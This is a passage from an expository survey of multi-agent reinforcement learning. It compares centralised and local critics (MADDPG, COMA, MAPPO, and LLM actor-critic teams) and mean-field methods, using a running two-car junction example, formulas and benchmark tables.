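Lowe and colleagues built multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) on DDPG, the predecessor of TD3. Agent $i$'s policy $\mu_i(o_i)$ gives one definite action for each observation. Its critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ estimates the agent's own return from every agent's action and some information $\mathbf{x}$ about the state, such as all the observations together. The critic learns to match the target

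$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(\mathbf{x}', a_1', \dots, a_n'), \qquad a_k' = \mu_k'(o_k')$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ and $o_k'$ describe the next step, and $Q_i'$ and $\mu_k'$ are slowly updated copies of the networks. The policy then follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_n)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

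The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as agent $i$ varies its own action. If braking slightly harder would raise car A's estimated return, the update makes A brake slightly harder. This slope exists only for continuous actions, like braking or steering. For the discrete messages in some test tasks, Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which replaces a discrete choice with a continuous approximation.

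Each MADDPG critic learns from its own agent's reward, so the method works unchanged when rewards differ or conflict. It only partly solves the problem of old data. A critic that receives both cars' actions can learn the junction's four payoffs from any mixture of old and new meetings, because the penalty for a crash is always 10. But the policy update in the published algorithm also takes the partners' actions from the replay buffer, so car A still adapts to how car B used to behave.

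Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with independent DDPG without changing any agent's reward, so the comparison tests only the critic. In one cooperative task, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target and must tell a listener, which can move but doesn't know the target. The listener reached the target in 84% of trials with MADDPG and 32% with DDPG. With four other independent methods, the rate was between 14% and 25%, and listeners trained with these four methods typically ignored the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. In a predator-prey task, where interests conflict, MADDPG predators touched DDPG prey 16.1 times per episode, while DDPG predators touched MADDPG prey 10.3 times.

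The critic's input grows with the number of agents. Lowe and colleagues suggested limiting it to nearby agents, and mean-field methods go further by averaging over the neighbours.

### COMA: what else could this agent have done?

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, were concerned with credit assignment in teams that share one reward. Their method, COMA, trains a single critic $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team and computes a separate advantage for each agent:

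$$A_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, which averages over the actions agent $i$ might have taken while holding the other agents' actions fixed.

Suppose the two cars at the junction both receive the average of their rewards, and each goes half the time. The average team reward is then −1.5. The table compares COMA's advantage with one that subtracts this average.

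| A's action | B's action | Team reward | Car A's advantage over the average | Car A's advantage in COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Go | −10 | −8.5 | −6 |
| Go | Yield | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Yield | Go | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Yield | Yield | 0 | 1.5 | −1 |

When both cars yield, the ordinary advantage is positive because 0 is better than −1.5, so A becomes more likely to yield again. COMA's advantage is negative because A would have done better to go while B was yielding. Averaged over B's actions, both methods give −2.5 for Go and 2.5 for Yield, so they push the policy in the same direction. Amato explains that the baseline does not bias the gradient because it does not depend on the action the agent took. For Go, COMA's values vary less around the average, with a standard deviation of 3.5 rather than 6.

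Difference rewards, an older approach, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken a default action. This usually requires extra simulations and a sensible choice of default. COMA uses its critic to make the comparison instead. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action available to agent $i$. For five agents with ten actions each, it needs 10 outputs rather than 100,000 to cover every joint action.

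Foerster and colleagues found that COMA performed better on average than other multi-agent actor-critic methods in a version of StarCraft with a restricted field of view. But Yu and colleagues cite a later benchmark in which COMA did clearly worse than MADDPG and QMix, a method that builds the team's value from individual agents' values.

### MAPPO: a value function with more input

MAPPO is a much smaller change from IPPO. Its critic $V_\phi(s)$ estimates the return from global information and does not take the agents' actions as input:

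$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

MAPPO uses the same clipped policy update as IPPO. Yu and colleagues define both methods for a common reward $r_t$, so in their experiments the two differ only in the critic's input. The junction has just one situation, so MAPPO's critic has no extra information there, and the two algorithms compute the same advantages.

| Design | What the critic estimates | Reward in the original design | Change needed for individual rewards |
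|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{a})$ for each agent | Individual | None |
| COMA | $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the team | Team | A separate estimate for each agent |
| MAPPO | $V(s)$ for the team | Team | A separate estimate for each agent |

Switching to individual rewards is a simple change for MAPPO, but it alters the purpose of COMA. COMA's counterfactual advantage then measures how an agent's action affected its own return, so it no longer assigns credit for a team result.

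### The same gradient on average

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in one important sense, a centralised critic does not help agents coordinate, although researchers often assume it does. The paper compares a local critic $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which takes one agent's history and action, with a centralised critic $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, which takes all agents' histories and actions. Both critics predict the team's return, and the proofs assume that both have already learned to do so accurately.

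The first step shows that the local value is an average of the centralised one:

$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a} \mid h_i, a_i}\left[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\right]$$

A recursive equation defines the local value in terms of the reward and the value one step later. The average on the right satisfies the same equation, which has only one solution, so the average equals the local value.

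The second step starts from agent $i$'s policy gradient, which with a centralised critic is the average of $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The factor $\nabla \log \pi_i$ depends only on the agent's own history and action, so averaging first over the other agents' histories and actions turns $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ into $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. The result is exactly the gradient from a local critic.

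In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first, 5 if both choose the third, and −30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average, so agent 1 learns to prefer the third. A centralised critic represents the 11 correctly, but the policy update still averages it with the −30, which causes the same relative overgeneralisation that affects independent learners. In experiments with 50 runs per method, agents with centralised and decentralised critics both settled on the third action, while a single controller choosing both actions found the 11.

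The result also holds without a shared reward if each agent has its own centralised critic, with $r_i$ replacing the team reward in both steps. The first step equates the rewards in the two critics' equations, which only requires that both critics predict the same agent's return. Lyu and colleagues describe history-based critics as leading a team to a local optimum, and this does require a shared reward, because agents with different rewards are not all improving the same objective.

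### More noise in each update

Two gradients can agree on average and still differ in how much they vary from sample to sample. Lyu and colleagues also prove that the centralised version varies at least as much. Since the averages are equal, only the average squares need comparing, and the average of a squared quantity is never smaller than the square of its average. The extra variance is

$$\mathbb{E}_{h_i, a_i}\left[\text{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\, \lVert \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \rVert^2\right]$$

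up to a constant factor. It is zero only if the other agents' histories and actions make no difference to the value wherever the agent's policy can still change. Like the first result, this one needs both critics to predict the same return but does not otherwise depend on a shared reward.

When each car at the junction goes with probability 3/14, a critic that receives both actions values A's Go at −10 if B goes and 3 if B yields. These values average 0.21, with a standard deviation of about 5.3. A local action-value critic gives 0.21 every time. Yield is also worth 0.21 on average, so A has no reason to change its policy, but the centralised critic's varying estimates still move the policy back and forth.

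This example applies only to critics that take the joint action as input, such as COMA's before COMA subtracts the baseline. It does not apply to MAPPO, whose critic does not take the joint action. IPPO and MAPPO both use the actual reward to compute the advantage, and at the junction that reward varies with B's choice in the same way for both.

A better-informed value function can even reduce the noise. Suppose B goes whenever its driver is in a hurry, which happens in 3 of every 14 meetings, and only the centralised critic receives this information. If A still goes with probability 3/14, MAPPO's critic predicts −1.36 for A when B's driver is in a hurry and 0.64 otherwise, while IPPO's predicts 0.21 in both cases. The standard deviation of Go's advantage falls from 5.3 to 4.5, and the variance of A's policy gradient falls by about a quarter. In games with several steps, the noise can rise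 or fall, because the advantage also includes the critic's estimate for the next state, which may vary with things the agent cannot observe.

### When the critic receives only the state

Many centralised critics take the current state as input but no history. This is a problem when agents have partial observations, because they act on what they remember, and the state does not include their memories.

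Lyu and colleagues prove this by considering two joint histories that leave the same probabilities over states. Because the agents have seen different things, they may behave differently from then on, and the two histories then have different values. The average state value is the same for both, so it must be wrong for at least one. They also prove that this error can carry over to the policy gradient. The problem arises from partial observation rather than the reward, so individual rewards would not remove it.

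One example is Dec-Tiger, a standard problem in which two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening gives a reward of −2 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. The agents receive 20 if both open the safe door, but lose 100 if they open different doors. Suppose they listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. At the start, listening is worth −16.2, but a critic that sees only the state values it at −18.2 wherever the tiger is. Its estimate stays at −18.2 even after both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, when they are almost certain to open the safe door next. The agents therefore cannot learn from this critic that gathering information was worthwhile.

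This also affects COMA, which uses the true state when it is available. Foerster and colleagues gave a convergence proof for COMA, but Lyu and colleagues point out that the proof holds only when agents observe everything.

Giving the critic both the state and the joint history removes the bias, because averaging its values over the possible states for a given history gives the correct history value. In theory, this still produces more variance than using the joint history alone. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless recommend it as the default for an unfamiliar task, and they describe MAPPO's value estimation as using both.

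State-only critics can still work well. In most of the StarCraft scenarios that Lyu and colleagues tested with COMA, the state-only version did best. Units there observe what is near them, and distant events rarely affect what they should do, so remembering the past adds little. The bias even helped in a box-pushing task, where agents could push a box to a near target for a reward of 10 or to a far one for a reward of 100. Only agents with the state-only critic learned to choose the far target.

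### Why centralised values can be easier to learn

These proofs all assume accurate critics, but in practice critics are still learning. The main argument for centralised critics, which Lyu and colleagues accept, is that this learning is harder for a local critic, because it has to average over partners' behaviour that it does not observe and revise that average whenever the behaviour changes.

At the junction, the local value of Go changes from negative to positive as B learns to yield. Until the local critic updates its estimate, it pushes A in the wrong direction. The four joint-action values that a centralised critic learns stay the same. In longer games they do change, but a critic with more information can usually adjust more easily.

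Centralised critics are easier to train than local critics, but they give noisier updates than local critics do once the local critics are accurate. This noise tends to grow with the number of agents.

In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, local and centralised history-based critics performed almost identically on most tasks, and the exceptions mostly favoured the local critic. In Dec-Tiger, agents with local critics did better than those with the centralised critic, which gave up listening and opened an agreed door on the first step. In a task where agents had to catch a moving target together, enlarging the grid from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 hurt the centralised version more. In a predator and prey task, however, a critic with both state and history did clearly better than one with only the state or only the histories.

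### What the MAPPO benchmarks measured

Yu and colleagues showed in 2021 that MAPPO could compete with off-policy methods such as QMix in multi-agent tasks, though many researchers had believed that PPO needed too much data to do so. On a StarCraft map with 6 units against 8, MAPPO's median win rate was 88% and QMix's was 9%. In six football scenarios, MAPPO succeeded in 66% to 95% of attempts and QMix in 3% to 16%.

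These results provide little evidence about centralised critics. In football, each player's observation already contains the full state, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm. In StarCraft, IPPO nearly matched MAPPO on almost every map. How the global information was presented sometimes mattered more than whether the critic received it. On one difficult map, MAPPO won 84% of games without redundant information in the critic's input and 63% with it, while IPPO won 83%. Results on that map varied widely between runs, so the ranking is uncertain.

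Hanabi gives the clearest evidence that a centralised critic helps, because MAPPO's critic received each player's own hidden cards as extra input. MAPPO and IPPO nearly tied with two players, but MAPPO led by 0.5 points with three, 1.1 with four and 2.3 with five. These cards are directly relevant to the return, and IPPO's critic has to average over more hidden possibilities as the number of players increases.

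Yu and colleagues also tested IPPO and MAPPO on the speaker and listener task from Lowe and colleagues' 2017 study. IPPO scored only slightly below MAPPO, although independent methods had done very badly in the earlier study. This suggests that part of MADDPG's large advantage came from weak baselines rather than the centralised critic, though the two studies reported different measures.

### Teams of language models

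The most direct recent comparison uses language models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, trained pairs of small models that work in parallel and share a reward. Each action is a complete response, and each episode lasts one or more turns. In CoLLM-DC, each agent has its own critic $V_{\phi_i}(h_{i,t})$, which receives only that agent's dialogue history. In CoLLM-CC, one critic $V_\phi(\mathbf{h}_t)$ receives both histories. As in MAPPO, the critics are value functions that do not take the current responses as input. Both versions also compute the one-step advantage as MAPPO does, with histories in place of the state. They use the same reward, so only the critic differs.

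A third method, MAGRPO, has no critic. It samples several joint responses at each turn and compares their eventual returns. The number of responses grows quickly with episode length because each joint response leads to a new set of samples. Two agents with four samples per turn generate 40 individual responses in a two-turn episode and 680 in a four-turn one. Liu and colleagues therefore used two samples per turn in the four-turn tasks, which lowers the total to 60. Without branching, a four-turn episode needs eight.

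Liu and colleagues used three kinds of task:

- In the writing tasks, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B summarised Reddit posts or expanded abstracts into introductions. The score combined length balance, similarity of style and the frequency of transition words.
- In the coding task, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B wrote a helper function and Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the main one.
- In Minecraft, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct built lettering together, or built a house while spiders attacked.

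The table gives average scores over five runs. Coding scores are the percentage of tests passed, and Minecraft scores measure overlap with the target building.

| Task | Turns | No critic (MAGRPO) | Local critics (CoLLM-DC) | Centralised critic (CoLLM-CC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions | 1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding | 2 | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Lettering | 4 | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
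| House | 4 | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

The centralised critic made almost no difference on the writing task, where feedback was frequent and episodes had one turn. On the coding task, where a single wrong token can make the whole program fail, it scored 16 points more than the local critics. Training with the centralised critic stabilised after about 2,000 steps, compared with 5,000 for MAGRPO, while the local version was still oscillating after 4,500. On the lettering task, the centralised critic scored 24 points more than local critics. On the house task, the difference in the building itself was smaller, but the agents kept 86% of their health with the centralised critic and 44% with local ones.

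Liu and colleagues attribute the failures of CoLLM-DC to non-stationarity that builds up over the turns, which agrees with the argument that local values are harder to learn. The team is also small, which limits the extra variance from the other agents. But the tasks differ in many ways besides their length and how often they give rewards, so the experiments do not show how much each factor matters. Four turns is also short compared with games such as StarCraft. Both kinds of critic received the turn number and the progress of the task, which local critics would not normally have. The centralised critic's lead therefore cannot come from that information, which makes the result more convincing.

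In a follow-up, *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) argue that long dialogues make it hard to extract what matters for the return. Their method, BCMAAC, gives each agent a recurrent network that condenses structured information available to that agent into a belief $c_{i,t}$. During training, this network also learns to predict hidden facts about the task and the partner's next action. The centralised critic then estimates the value from these beliefs, as $V_\phi(c_{1,t}, \dots, c_{n,t})$, rather than from the raw histories. This loses nothing if the beliefs retain everything relevant to future rewards, but otherwise the critic may confuse situations that have different values.

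Chen and colleagues compared it with a plain centralised critic on six two-agent tasks. All scores are percentages. Those for the web tasks measure how well the answers match, and the rest are success rates.

| Task | One agent | Plain centralised critic | BCMAAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft: gathering resources | 70.1 | 78.4 | 92.8 |
| Minecraft: building a bridge | 30.1 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Web: searching across languages | 51.9 | 45.1 | 53.2 |
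| Web: combining sources | 19.7 | 47.6 | 58.5 |
| Tools: operating a phone | 55.8 | 59.2 | 77.5 |
| Tools: editing files | 66.9 | 58.9 | 73.0 |

Versions that learned to predict only the hidden facts or only the partner's action scored between the plain critic and the full method on every task. The test sets have only 3 to 30 problems each, so some of the differences may not be reliable. Chen and colleagues also give each agent's belief to its policy, in training and in use. The improvement may therefore come from better-informed decisions as well as from a better critic. Separating the two would require a version in which only the critic receives the beliefs.

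## How do mean-field methods summarise the other agents?

Condensing each agent's history, as BCMAAC does, shortens the critic's input, but the critic still takes input from every agent. If 40 cars each control steering and acceleration, a critic like MADDPG's takes 80 numbers for the actions alone, and its fixed input size is a problem whenever a car leaves the road. Mean-field methods replace the other agents with an average. The critic then takes four numbers for the actions, two for the car itself and two for its average neighbour, however many neighbours there are.

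### From many neighbours to one average

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, borrowed the idea from physics, where a mean field stands in for the combined effect of many particles on one. Their derivation starts with an assumption. Agent $i$'s action value is an average of terms that each involve only one of its $N_i$ neighbours:

$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{k} Q_i(s, a_i, a_k)$$

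In the next step, each discrete action becomes a list of zeros with a single 1, so Go is $(1, 0)$ and Yield is $(0, 1)$. The mean action $\bar{a}_i$ is the share of neighbours that chose each action. If one of four neighbours goes, $\bar{a}_i = (0.25, 0.75)$. Each neighbour's action is this mean plus a deviation, $a_k = \bar{a}_i + \delta_k$. The deviation is $(0.75, -0.75)$ for the car that goes and $(-0.25, 0.25)$ for each of the three that yield, and the four deviations sum to zero.

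Yang and colleagues then expand each pairwise term around the mean action with Taylor's theorem:

$$Q_i(s, a_i, a_k) = Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i) + \nabla Q_i \cdot \delta_k + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_k \cdot \nabla^2 Q_i \cdot \delta_k$$

The gradient $\nabla Q_i$ is taken at the mean action, so it is the same for every neighbour. Averaging over the neighbours therefore multiplies it by the average deviation, which is zero, and the first-order term disappears. What remains is

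$$Q_i(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i) + \frac{1}{2N_i}\sum_k R_k, \qquad R_k = \delta_k \cdot \nabla^2 Q_i \cdot \delta_k$$

where the second derivatives $\nabla^2 Q_i$ are taken at some point between the mean action and $a_k$. The mean-field approximation drops the sum.

The size of the error depends on how curved $Q_i$ is. If its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved, the curvature lies between $-M$ and $M$. The squared length of a deviation is at most 2, so each $R_k$ lies between $-2M$ and $2M$, and the error lies between $-M$ and $M$. This bound does not shrink as the number of neighbours grows. Yang and colleagues argue that the remainders tend to cancel when the neighbours are similar and close by. They cannot cancel if $Q_i$ curves the same way everywhere, because all the remainders have the same sign.

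For discrete actions, the Taylor step need not introduce any error. The pairwise value is defined only at the pure actions, so it can be extended linearly between them, which gives $M = 0$. The pairwise assumption is stronger. Suppose car A goes while one of its four neighbours also goes and the other three yield. Using the junction's payoffs, the pairwise average is $(-10 + 3 + 3 + 3)/4 = -0.25$. But one collision is enough to wreck the car, so the true payoff is much closer to −10.

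The algorithm is more flexible than its derivation suggests, because a neural network that receives the mean action can learn any function of it, including one that drops steeply as soon as the share of cars going rises above zero. But the network cannot determine from the mean action which neighbour went, because a share of 25% is the same whether the moving car is directly ahead or on the far side of the junction.

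### Mean-field Q-learning and actor-critic

Yang and colleagues built two algorithms on this approximation. Mean-field Q-learning (MF-Q) updates the estimate after each step with

$$Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i) + \alpha\left[r_i + \gamma v_i(s')\right]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $v_i(s')$ is the average of $Q_i$ in the next state over the agent's own policy and its neighbours' likely actions. In a toy example, nine agents on a grid each point up or down, and an agent receives 2 if all four of its neighbours match it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no later steps to consider, one such success raises an estimate of 0.82 to 0.94.

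The policy picks actions with higher values more often:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s, \bar{a}_i) = \frac{\exp(\beta Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta Q_i(s, a', \bar{a}_i))}$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the choice less random. (The published formula has a minus sign before $\beta$, which is probably a mistake because it would favour the worst actions.) Each agent's policy depends on the mean action, which itself depends on every agent's policy. MF-Q therefore starts from the previous mean action, lets all agents choose, computes the new mean and repeats.

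Mean-field actor-critic (MF-AC) trains the same kind of critic but has a separate policy network, which it updates along

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\; Q_i(s, a_i, \bar{a}_i)$$

After training, an MF-Q agent still needs to know its neighbours' most recent actions, because the mean action is an input to its policy, whereas an MF-AC agent does not, because only its critic uses the mean action. In both methods, each agent maximises its own reward.

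Yang and colleagues prove that MF-Q converges to the values of a Nash equilibrium, but under a demanding condition. In every state and at every point in training, the one-step game defined by the current value estimates must have an equilibrium where either every agent gets its best possible result, or no agent gains by changing its own action and none is hurt when others change theirs. The junction has no such equilibrium. When A goes and B yields, B would prefer the reverse, and A would drop from 3 to −10 if B went too. The Prisoner's Dilemma does meet the condition, at mutual defection.

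Another difficulty with the proof is that showing the mean action settles requires the policies to stay random enough, but a separate assumption has their randomness fade to zero. Yang and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in practice even when the condition on equilibria did not hold.

### Tests with hundreds of agents

In the first test, Gaussian Squeeze, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9, and the team scores well only if the total is near 400. Every method did well with 100 agents, but this means little because random choices already total about 450, which is almost ideal. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC still learned, while three versions of independent Q-learning and a variant of MADDPG failed completely. Random choices by 500 agents total about 2,250, where the score is practically zero, so the larger tests also show whether a method can find the rewarded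 totals at all.

The battle game is closer to a mixed-motive setting. Two armies of 64 agents fight on a grid. Each agent receives a reward of 5 for a kill and 0.2 for attacking an enemy, and loses 0.1 for being attacked or killed, 0.1 for attacking an empty square and 0.005 for every move. Yang and colleagues trained four methods by self-play for 2,000 rounds each, then matched them against one another for another 2,000 rounds. They left out MADDPG because its critic cannot handle the drop in the number of agents as they die.

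MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and MF-AC clearly beat the same actor-critic without the mean action. The ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so choosing Q-learning over actor-critic mattered more than adding the mean action. Yang and colleagues suggest that replaying old experience made Q-learning more stable.

All four methods used the same rewards, so these comparisons test only the effect of the information each method uses. Comparing MF-AC with plain actor-critic tests the effect of giving the critic the mean action. MF-Q's advantage over independent Q-learning is harder to interpret because MF-Q agents see the mean action while fighting as well as during training.

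### How MFPO averages the traffic

For their driving simulations, Peng and colleagues moved the idea from MF-AC to PPO, which handles continuous steering and acceleration. MFPO finds all the cars within 10 metres and averages their states and their actions. It feeds both averages to the critic, together with the car's own observation. The policy receives only the car's own observation, and the reward is the car's own. (CoPO uses the same radius, but to average the neighbours' rewards.)

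Peng and colleagues chose this design by comparing four critics in their Roundabout environment, which starts with 40 cars. Two critics received an average over the cars within 10 metres, and two received a single list of the states of the four nearest cars. One critic in each pair also received the neighbours' actions. Training was more stable with averages than with lists, and adding the actions also helped, so MFPO uses the average with actions.

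Lists can be unstable partly because the car in each position keeps changing. When one car overtakes another, the third-nearest may become the second-nearest, and the critic's input jumps although the traffic has hardly changed. An average does not depend on the order, but it still changes abruptly when a car enters or leaves the radius. Peng and colleagues give this constant turnover as a likely reason why MFPO had a lower success rate than IPPO in four of their five environments. They chose the critic design using Roundabout alone, so another design might have worked better in the other environments.

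Averaging continuous quantities also loses more than averaging discrete actions does. Suppose each neighbour's state includes its position along the road, measured from the car itself. One neighbour is 8 metres behind and another is 8 metres ahead:

$$\frac{(-8) + 8}{2} = 0$$

If one car is 8 metres ahead and another is 8 metres behind, the critic receives an average position of 0 metres, which wrongly indicates a collision. Averaging can also hide a danger. If one car is 2 metres ahead and another is 10 metres behind, the average is −4 metres, which looks like a single car at a reasonable distance behind. Similarly, a stopped car and a fast car can have the same average speed as two cars at medium speed.

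The derivation by Yang and colleagues avoids this for discrete actions because the mean of those lists of zeros and ones gives how many neighbours chose each action, whereas an average position gives no such counts. The value also changes sharply when a nearby car's position is close to zero, so $M$ is large and the dropped remainder is not small.

### Mean-field games and mean-field control

"Mean field" also names a body of mathematics about very large populations, in which a single representative agent interacts with the distribution of everyone else. In *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, Carmona and Laurière (2026) distinguish two problems. In a mean-field game, the representative agent takes the population's behaviour as given and chooses its own best response. A solution is an equilibrium, where everyone's best responses together produce that same population behaviour. In mean-field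 control, a planner chooses one policy for everybody to minimise the average cost, taking into account how that policy changes the population.

A standard routing example shows the difference. A large number of drivers choose between a highway that always takes 60 minutes and a side road that takes $60x$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of drivers using it. A selfish driver takes the side road whenever $x$ is below 1, because it is faster. In the mean-field game everyone therefore ends up on it, and the trip takes 60 minutes. A planner minimises the average time,

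$$60x^2 + 60(1-x)$$

which is lowest at $x = 0.5$. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and half take 60, for an average of 45. The roads and the information are the same in both cases, and only the objective differs. The choice between a game and a control problem is thus a choice of reward, while using a population average as an input is a choice of information.

### Four methods with similar names

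Several methods combine PPO with some form of mean field, and their names are easy to confuse. *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes MF-PPO for a single cooperative population. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (Jeloka, Guan and Tsiotras, 2025) proposes MF-MAPPO for two competing teams. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (Wibault, Forkel and colleagues, 2026) uses IPPO as a baseline on mean-field games.

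| Method | Who is selfish? | What the policy sees at execution |
|---|---|---|
| MFPO | Every agent | Its own observation |
| MF-PPO | Nobody: all agents share one reward | Its own state and the distribution of all agents (one tested version sees only its own observation) |
| MF-MAPPO | Each team, but not the agents within it | Its own state and the distributions of both teams |
| IPPO on a mean-field game | Every agent | Its own state and a public signal about the population |

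MFPO is the only one of the four that averages over a small, changing neighbourhood. The others describe a whole population.

#### MF-PPO: transform first, then average

Li and colleagues assume that agents are interchangeable, so swapping two of them changes neither the team's reward nor what happens next. They prove that some optimal policy then ignores the agents' identities, and that the value depends only on an agent's own state and the distribution of the others' states. This makes the problem much smaller, because many arrangements of agents share the same distribution. Twenty agents that are each either on or off a roundabout can be arranged in 1,048,576 ways, but the number on the roundabout has only 21 possible values.

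They criticise the averaging of neighbours' actions as poorly motivated, and note that it usually relies on knowing in advance which agents interact. Their own networks do not average raw states. Each one first passes every other agent's state $s'$ through a small network $\phi$, averages the results, and passes the average through a second network $h$:

$$F(s, \mathbf{s}, a) = h\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s' \in \mathbf{s}} \phi(s, s', a)\right)$$

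This design, known as Deep Sets, can avoid the mistake with the two cars 8 metres away. If $\phi$ learns to output 1 for a car within 2 metres and 0 otherwise, the average for those two cars is 0, which gives the critic no basis for predicting a collision. A car 2 metres ahead and another 10 metres behind give an average of 0.5, which still indicates that a car is dangerously close.

Li and colleagues also prove that MF-PPO approaches the best possible team result, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ iterations. The version in the proof penalises large policy changes instead of clipping them. The proof also requires many agents and very wide networks. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many iterations, and the theorem then requires up to 64 times as many agents and a policy network up to 4,096 times as wide.

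In one experiment, agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, in teams of 6, 15, 30 and 200. Deep Sets-style critics learned faster or reached higher rewards than ordinary networks, graph networks and a version of Yang and colleagues' method, all with about the same number of weights. For teams of 15 or more, however, Li and colleagues replaced PPO with MADDPG because it learned faster, so their results for 200 agents support the critic's design but don't show how well it works with PPO.

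#### MF-MAPPO: a critic with less information

Jeloka and colleagues study two competing teams, where one team's gain is the other's loss and teammates share both a reward and a policy network. They prove that sharing a policy network reduces a team's reward only slightly when both teams are large, even if the opponents all behave differently from one another. The possible reduction shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the smaller team.

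MF-MAPPO's critic receives only the two teams' distributions. In the battlefield game, 100 Blue agents try to reach target squares while 100 Red agents block them. The table gives Blue's average score over ten seeds for each method used to train Blue, with Red always trained with MF-MAPPO.

| Blue's method | What Blue's critic receives | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| MF-IPPO | Own state, own team's distribution | 36.1 |
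| MAPPO, shared parameters | Own state, both distributions | 54.4 |
| MAPPO, centralised critic | Every agent's state, both distributions | 62.0 |
| MF-MAPPO | Both distributions | 76.3 |

The critic that sees every agent's state did worse than MF-MAPPO's critic, even though it has all the same information and more. For a team with a common reward and a common policy, the value depends only on the two distributions, so the extra information is redundant. Yu and colleagues found a similar effect in StarCraft, where removing redundant inputs raised MAPPO's win rate on one hard map. Jeloka and colleagues adapted the other three methods themselves, so differences in tuning may account for some of the gap. In a simpler game based on rock-paper-scissors, where they could calculate the equilibrium exactly, all four methods came close to it.

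The result does not hold for agents with separate rewards. A car's expected return depends on its position, but a critic that received only the distribution of traffic would give the same value to a car at its exit and a car stuck in a queue.

MF-MAPPO's policies also need both distributions after training, but an army rarely knows exactly where its opponents are. Jeloka and colleagues let agents estimate the opposing distribution by exchanging messages with their neighbours. They also add a training penalty that keeps a policy from reacting strongly to small errors in the estimate. They prove that the resulting loss in performance grows at most in proportion to the error, apart from a term that shrinks as the teams grow.

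#### IPPO on partially observed mean-field games

Most mean-field game algorithms assume that agents can observe the whole population. Wibault and colleagues consider agents that know their own state but receive only a public signal about everyone else, such as a price. Random events may also affect the whole population at once. Their algorithm, recurrent structural policy gradient (RSPG), uses the history of the public signal. It samples only the shared random events and calculates expected returns exactly from known rules for how an individual moves between states.

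In the Beach Bar environment, agents are rewarded for being near a bar while it is open. In half of the episodes the bar closes midway, and agents right beside it then receive a large penalty. They observe where the bar is, whether it is open and the average position of the crowd, but not the time. An agent without memory therefore cannot tell that closing time may be near.

Wibault and colleagues measured exploitability, the amount one agent could gain by changing its policy while everyone else kept theirs. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium. They let the deviating agent observe everything, so the figure overstates how much an agent with the others' limited information could gain. Over ten seeds, RSPG had the lowest or second-lowest exploitability in all three environments. Ordinary IPPO did poorly in Beach Bar and in a task where agents benefit from gathering.

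This is mainly evidence that memory helps. The version of RSPG without memory also failed in those two environments, while a version of IPPO with memory learned to move away from the bar before it might close. RSPG converged about ten times faster than IPPO and the other methods that learn only from samples, but it had access to the rules of movement. There is no proof that RSPG converges to an equilibrium, although its training was stable in every experiment.

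### What the theory requires

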